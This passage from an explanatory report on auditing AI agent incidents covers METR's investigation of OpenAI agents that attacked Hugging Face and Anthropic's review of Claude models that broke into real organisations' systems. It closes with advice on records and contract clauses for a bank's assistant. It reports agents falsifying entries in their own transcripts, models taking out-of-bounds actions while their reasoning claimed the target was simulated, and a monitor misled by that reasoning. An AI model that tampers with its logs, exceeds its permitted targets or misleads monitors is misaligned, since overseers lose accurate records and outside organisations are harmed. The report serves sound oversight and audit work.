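To test the method, the investigators hid each known time in turn and estimated it from the others. Across about 139,000 cases, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours. The test was easier than the real task because the known times tended to be close together. The estimates are good enough to show how the attack grew over an afternoon, but not which of two agents acted first if the actions were seconds apart.

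**False entries.** Many agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts because they wrongly assumed that an automated grader would read them. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which some recorded commands were not the ones that ran. All the cases it found were small tests and easy to recognise. The true number is probably higher, because METR's AI classifier missed some known examples.

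OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. METR found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record, so an auditor should find out which record they use and compare it with the transcripts. A hash chain would not have exposed the false entries, because they were already false when they were first recorded.

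METR's report gives unusual prominence to the limits of its evidence. The table adds the kind of conclusion that each gap in that evidence could change.

| Gap | Estimated size | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent by other routes | At most 5% of the forbidden messages sent through the package store, by OpenAI's estimate; an unknown but probably small number elsewhere | Who shared a discovery first |
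| Activity missing from transcripts | A little under 10% | What one agent did just before its environment was reset |
| False entries | At least 96 transcripts | Any finding that depends on a single tool call |
| A copy of the board made on July 20, after agents had regained administrator control | Unknown; METR saw attempts to delete messages but no successes | Whether the board's contents are complete |
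| Many agents stopping at once early on July 12 | No known cause | Whether the agents would have achieved their aim |

### Anthropic's search for similar cases

After OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21, Anthropic began a review on July 23 to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Within a day of starting, Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach by July 30 had not noticed the break-ins.

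The review missed a fourth incident. To save time, Anthropic had used AI agents to search for the relevant transcripts, and they overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR. One of the missing runs, from January 2026, contained another break-in. Because that run was not among the 141,006 transcripts reviewed, reading them more carefully would not have revealed the break-in.

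Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

Finding all four known incidents is encouraging but weak evidence that the search would catch others. If the search detects a share r of such incidents, the chance that it finds all four is r⁴. A search that misses half of them would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search. It could learn more by adding transcripts of invented incidents to the records and checking whether the search finds them.

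### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

All four incidents happened during exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's systems. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In July Anthropic wrote that Claude believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The main evidence was the models' written reasoning, which often described the internet as simulated.

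In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. By then it had run more tests, particularly on Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model recognise a real system? | Show each tool result separately to a fresh copy of the model | The copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems; the original reasoning clearly did so for about 1% of actions |
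| Did signs of a real system change what it did? | Rerun the model from just before it committed to the plan, with stronger signs added | It said the target might be real in about 88% of reruns instead of 11%, but took out-of-bounds actions in about 45% either way |
| Would a plain statement stop it? | Add a line saying that the target was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so |
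| Did its answers depend on who would read them? | Ask about possible harm, and describe the answer as private | It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers instead of 13% |

Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task and that its actions were reckless. It found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. The reruns are also limited because they start partway through a transcript, so the model may simply be continuing the earlier text.

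The September analysis also weakened a hopeful finding from July. One research model had stopped its attack after recognising that the target was real, and Anthropic had cautiously suggested that newer models might behave better. But when Anthropic reran the model from the same point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time. The original transcript had recorded a lucky outcome, but nobody could have known that from the transcript alone.

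Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, acknowledged in its reasoning that its target was a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. In reruns, evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access reduced the share of reruns in which the model acted against the target from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. The July report gave one explanation for these incidents, but they needed at least two.

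An auditor investigating the refund could make the same mistake if they read "the note gives a new account number" in the model's reasoning and closed the case without doing the reruns described earlier.

### How far to trust AI reviewers

Nobody could have read all these transcripts, so both investigations relied on AI to review them. Benchmarks from 2025 suggested that models were poor at this. *Who&When* contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which people marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. The best methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. The 11% score mentioned earlier comes from *TRAIL*, another benchmark from that year.

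Those scores are too old to describe current models, and finding a mistake in an ordinary task is different from recognising misconduct. More recently, Anthropic tested a monitor on transcripts of its own incidents. The monitor is based on Claude Opus 4.8 and is designed to catch sabotage and unusually reckless actions.

The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's claims to be in a simulation convinced the monitor too. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. But the monitor caught the research model's incident only because that model had written about the harm it was causing, and found nothing in the tool calls and results alone. An auditor should run the review both with and without the reasoning, and follow up on anything that either version flags.

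METR used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the incident. The agents used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. For example, an agent in the incident had submitted malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and the reviewing agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

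GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR didn't catch it lying but couldn't rule out that it had. Anthropic likewise used Claude to review Claude. An auditor can reduce this risk by giving a sample of the same transcripts to a model from another developer, although the two might still share some blind spots.

METR still thought the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the available time without AI. It expected that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but three people could not have read more than a thousand such transcripts in six days.

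Comparisons are often more reliable than totals. Anthropic has the most confidence in results that compare an AI grader's output under different conditions. Suppose a grader catches 80% of harmful actions and raises no false alarms. If a warning reduces the true rate of harmful actions from 50% to 10%, the measured rate will fall from 40% to 8%. Both measured rates are too low, but the fivefold reduction is correct. The comparison becomes unreliable if the warning also changes how easy the harmful actions are to recognise.

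Checking a random sample of the transcripts the AI did not flag can reveal common errors, but it is nearly useless for rare ones. Anthropic's first stage left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. If ten of them contained serious incidents, a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 0.02% chance of including at least one.

It works better to start from a different record, as METR did when it traced messages back to transcripts. The bank can search its ledger for every refund that went to an account other than the one that paid the fee. An ordinary database query can do this without AI, and it doesn't depend on what the assistant wrote about its own actions. AI reviewers can then look for the faulty step in the transcripts for those refunds, and a person can check each transcript against the gateway and harness records before the bank tells a customer what happened.

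## Getting records from layers that other companies run

To check a transcript against the gateway and harness records, the bank needs all of them, and other companies may hold some. How much it can get depends first on how it hosts the assistant and then on its contracts.

### Three ways to host the assistant

The bank could download an open-weight model and run everything on its own machines. It could write its own harness and send each model call to a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Or it could use a managed agent service, where the provider also runs the harness and the sandbox. In all three cases the bank runs the payment server and the ledger.

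| | Open weights on the bank's machines | Hosted model, bank's harness | Managed agent service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the ledger and the payment server's log | Bank | Bank | Bank |
| Who holds the log of proposed, refused and failed tool calls | Bank | Bank | Provider; the bank sees only calls that reach its own servers, plus whatever it exports |
| Who holds the exact text the model read | Bank | Bank, except for anything the provider adds | Provider |
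| Who holds the weights and serving records | Bank | Provider | Provider |
| How long the records last | As long as the bank chooses | The bank's choice for its own records, the provider's terms for the rest | The provider's terms, unless the bank exports copies |
| Who can stop a payment | Bank | Bank | Bank, at its payment server |
| Who can stop the whole assistant | Bank | Either | Either |
| What the bank could show a regulator | Every step, and a rerun on the same weights | Where the stranger's account number first appeared, but not which server produced it | The payment and the call that requested it; the rest as the provider reports it |

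The first arrangement gives the fullest account, provided the bank turned on the runtime records before the refund. But it leaves the records with one owner, so without outside witnesses a regulator has to trust the bank that nobody edited them. The company that trained the model still holds the training data and its own test results. If the bank rents its machines, the cloud company also holds some of the hardware records.

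With a hosted model, the bank can answer most questions about the refund because its own harness assembled the input and received the output. Answering the others requires the provider's records, which may not be kept long enough. In 2025, OpenAI usually kept its abuse-monitoring logs for API customers for up to 30 days, according to its documentation, so they would normally be gone if a bank customer complained after five weeks. Some API customers negotiate for the provider to keep no text. If the bank did this, it would protect privacy but lose the only copy of the conversation that its staff can't edit.

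In a managed service, the bank relies on the provider's harness to record its own actions. Anthropic keeps the session log of its Managed Agents service until the customer deletes it, which is better for an auditor than a 30-day limit. The bank should still run the payment gateway itself, so that it can refuse a payment and record the refusal even when it doesn't control the harness.

An export's name is a poor guide to its contents. In 2025, OpenAI's audit-log interface for API customers listed administrative events, such as creating an access key, but not prompts or replies. Before signing a contract, the bank should run one test refund and ask the provider to export everything it holds about that refund.

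### Who is responsible when several companies take part

Cobbe, Veale and Singh, in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), describe systems whose results depend on several companies working together. Data flows between the companies, but each controls only its own part. They call the limit of what a company can see along the chain its "accountability horizon". The bank knows its model provider but may not know whose chips processed the request, and the provider may not know that its model is making payments.

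The chain can also change from one request to the next, for example when a routing service picks a different provider. After the mistaken refund, the customer would have lost money even though each company could give a truthful account of its own part. The cloud company could say that its machines ran the right software, the provider could say that it served the model named in the contract, and the bank could say that it approved a limit of $500.

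Engineers can lose sight of responsibility in the same way. For *Dislocated accountabilities in the AI supply chain* (2023), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers. Many thought someone earlier or later in the chain should answer the questions in responsible-AI guidelines. Widder and Nafus connect this attitude to the habit of building software from modules. Their interviews can't show how often this attitude leads to harm, but auditors will recognise the problem of a gap that everyone assumed someone else was covering.

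The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, keeps a bank fully responsible for its legal duties even when it buys computing services from other companies. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank and its regulator rights of access, inspection and audit. A fee-refund assistant might not support such a function, but a bank that already negotiates these rights for its payment systems can ask for them for the assistant too.

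### One operator or several

If one company runs every layer, it can search all the records without asking permission, match them with its own release history and install a fix. Anthropic had this advantage over its customers when Claude Code got worse in spring 2026. Its search of 481 million transcripts would have been very hard to arrange across several companies.

Investigations can be slower when different companies hold the records. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI about its break-in by the time OpenAI connected its own transcripts with the attack, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But running every layer doesn't guarantee a quick response, since Anthropic took a month to deploy a fix for its own routing error in 2025.

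People who prefer separate operators reply that a company that runs every layer audits itself. It decides what to record, what counts as an incident and whom to tell. Microsoft knew that entries were missing from its customers' Copilot logs and did not plan to notify them. OpenAI's staff treated three alerts about their own agents as infrastructure problems, while Hugging Face recognised an intrusion.

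Outsiders also find faults in systems that insiders had good reason to test. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in 2026 in which outside researchers spent three weeks attacking a company's internal system for monitoring its agents, first at Anthropic and later at OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. Anthropic found its fourth incident only because it was gathering transcripts for an outside investigation.

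But a second operator doesn't help if it isn't checking for faults. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July hadn't noticed that Claude had broken into their systems. A supplier and its customer may also both prefer to keep quiet about a fault. All of this evidence comes from incidents that became public, so it leaves out faults that integrated companies fixed quietly or never found.

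Based on the available evidence, a company with access to every layer is better at finding the cause of a fault, but an outsider is often better at noticing that a record is missing or wrong. The bank therefore needs one team that can join all the records, and at least one important record that the team doesn't control, such as the receiving bank's record of the $240.

Splitting the layers between companies hinders an audit less if shared identifiers link their records. A contract can set how long the provider keeps its records. A daily export gives the bank a copy before anyone knows which refund a customer will dispute, so if someone at the provider later alters a record, it will no longer match the bank's copy.

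These measures can't produce a record that the supplier never made, such as the batch size at 2:15 that afternoon. They also can't make a company's audit of itself independent, and independence is the usual reason for bringing in an outside auditor.

### What outside auditors examine

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) divides audits into three kinds. A governance audit examines the company that provides the model, including how it manages risk and who makes decisions. A model audit tests the model before release, without assuming a particular use. An application audit examines a product built on the model and its effects over time. The findings of each are supposed to inform the others. For instance, if a model audit found that the model sometimes miscopied long numbers, an application auditor would know to test account numbers.

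In the refund case, a governance audit of the provider might cover who approves changes to the load balancer, and a model audit might measure how often the model miscopies a number. Neither would reveal that the bank's own gateway rule had no condition on the recipient. An application audit should reveal this, and the bank can commission one without anyone's permission.

In this scheme, the runtime layer doesn't clearly belong to any one audit. Anthropic's 2025 routing error occurred even though the model had been tested and the company had release procedures. An application auditor would have noticed it only if the test requests happened to reach the wrong servers. The bank should ask which audit, if any, covers the serving software.

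*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose four assurance levels were described earlier, addresses the separate question of how much the auditor has to rely on the company's own statements. The highest level would require continuous checks that still work if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. A report can therefore cover the right subject at an assurance level too low to support its conclusion, so the bank should ask about both the subject and the level.

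The word "audit" also needs care. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR asked people not to describe its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as auditing. METR did that work under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found.

### The terms METR received in 2026

By 2026 METR could publish much more. In February and March, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). After the summer's break-ins, it agreed on terms with OpenAI and Anthropic for two separate investigations.

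| | OpenAI: the Hugging Face break-in | Anthropic: four break-ins by Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two days on site at first, six in the end | Eight weeks at first, with extensions if both sides agree |
| Period covered | June 26 to July 13, set by OpenAI | Includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
| Data | Datasets that OpenAI supplied, some at METR's request | Wide-ranging access, as Anthropic describes it |
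| Staff | Nine researchers answered questions in some depth | Employees may share confidential information |

METR agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR couldn't query OpenAI's infrastructure directly. It also couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use it either.

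METR's inability to run the model was probably the most serious restriction. Anthropic changed its explanation of its own incidents largely because it could rerun the models with altered evidence. METR could read what OpenAI's research model had written, but could not test whether the model would have acted differently if, say, a notice had forbidden access.

According to The Decoder, METR said shortly before the investigation that a thorough one would require running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. METR expected this to take weeks or months, but thought a narrower first investigation could establish basic facts sooner. At OpenAI, it got most of the transcripts and interviewed staff, but could not run every model involved or search the training data.

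OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report. METR's private version quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. But METR had the right to describe the terms of its access, and it stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

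Readers criticised these terms soon after the report came out. They objected that three people were far too few, and that the company under investigation had chosen the dates and could cut the text. Some argued that such a report shouldn't be called independent, since OpenAI could decline to invite METR next time. One suggested giving auditors the kind of access that air-crash investigators have, and requiring it by law if necessary.

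METR says in its report that it accepted because it depends on good relations with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from letting outsiders investigate serious incidents. It admits that these concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but stands by its findings. It also values having been brought in early, while OpenAI was still conducting its own investigation. Its only payment was free use of OpenAI's models.

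The critics are right about the structure, because everything after the first two days depended on OpenAI's goodwill. METR's admission is candid, but readers can't tell which passages it applies to. OpenAI did respond when METR reported gaps. The later visits greatly improved the evidence, so the findings on the seven questions are much better supported than the original terms would have allowed. They don't show that OpenAI has fixed the cause, which METR had no chance to examine.

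The written terms of the Anthropic agreement look better. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, although an extension formally needs both sides to agree. If the work began when Anthropic announced it in September, the first eight weeks ended in November. METR's list of updates had no report on these incidents on November 23, 2026, and its home page featured none on December 5. Neither page includes everything METR publishes, but no result is visible yet to compare with the OpenAI report.

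### Access for the auditor and evidence for the reader

Anthropic has since gone further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic can't veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

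The lack of a veto is a real change. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under earlier terms that allowed Anthropic to block the review or redact any part of it, though it did neither. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

An auditor with more access may still be unable to publish what it sees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

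That makes METR's independence matter more. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison, and this objection is hard to answer because a bank can't remove its supervisors. The promise not to veto reports, which came a month later, protects what METR writes but not its access.

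In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because AI companies don't make standard claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might escape human control. Cotra was one of METR's investigators at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity.

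The bank's auditor has an easier job, because a few records can refute the claim that every refund went to the account that paid the fee. Whether the auditor can get those records depends mostly on contracts with the companies that hold them.

### Clauses to ask for

| Subject | What the contract should say | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | The provider stores the bank's trace ID with its own request ID and returns both | Staff match records by time and may pick the wrong request |
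| Retention | Serving records last as long as customers can complain; the provider may delete the text sooner if the bank has a copy | The server's identity is gone before the complaint arrives |
| Holds | The provider suspends deletion for named requests within one working day | Routine deletion removes evidence during a dispute |
| Exports | Every day, in a documented format, with refused and failed calls and sequence numbers | The bank finds out what an export omits only when it needs it |
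| Notices | The provider reports changes to models, filters and routing, and any gap in past logs | Customers keep relying on a faulty log, as with Copilot |
| Reruns | The bank can test a retired model while a complaint about it is open | Nobody can check whether the model would repeat the error |
| Stopping | The bank can stop a single run or the whole assistant, and receives a record of when each stopped | Staff cut off every customer to stop one payment, or can't tell whether it stopped |
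| Audit | The bank or its regulator chooses the auditor, the period and the questions; the auditor can test whether the data are complete | The company under investigation sets the limits |
| Publication | No veto; redactions only for listed reasons; the auditor may say what is missing and whether it matters | Readers can't tell a clean report from a censored one |
| Subcontractors | The provider names them and passes these duties on to them | The records stop at the first company in the chain |

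A single bank is unlikely to get all of this from a large provider. It is most worth insisting on identifiers, holds and notices of gaps in the logs, because they require little from the provider and the bank can't replace them later. The right to choose the auditor's questions will be harder to get, and banks might do better to ask for it together or through their regulator.

The bank should also test the contract before it goes live. It can make a test refund, wait until the day before the shortest retention period ends, and ask each supplier for its records of that refund. The test could reveal delays, such as a provider taking three weeks to find the right department, before a customer's $240 is at stake.
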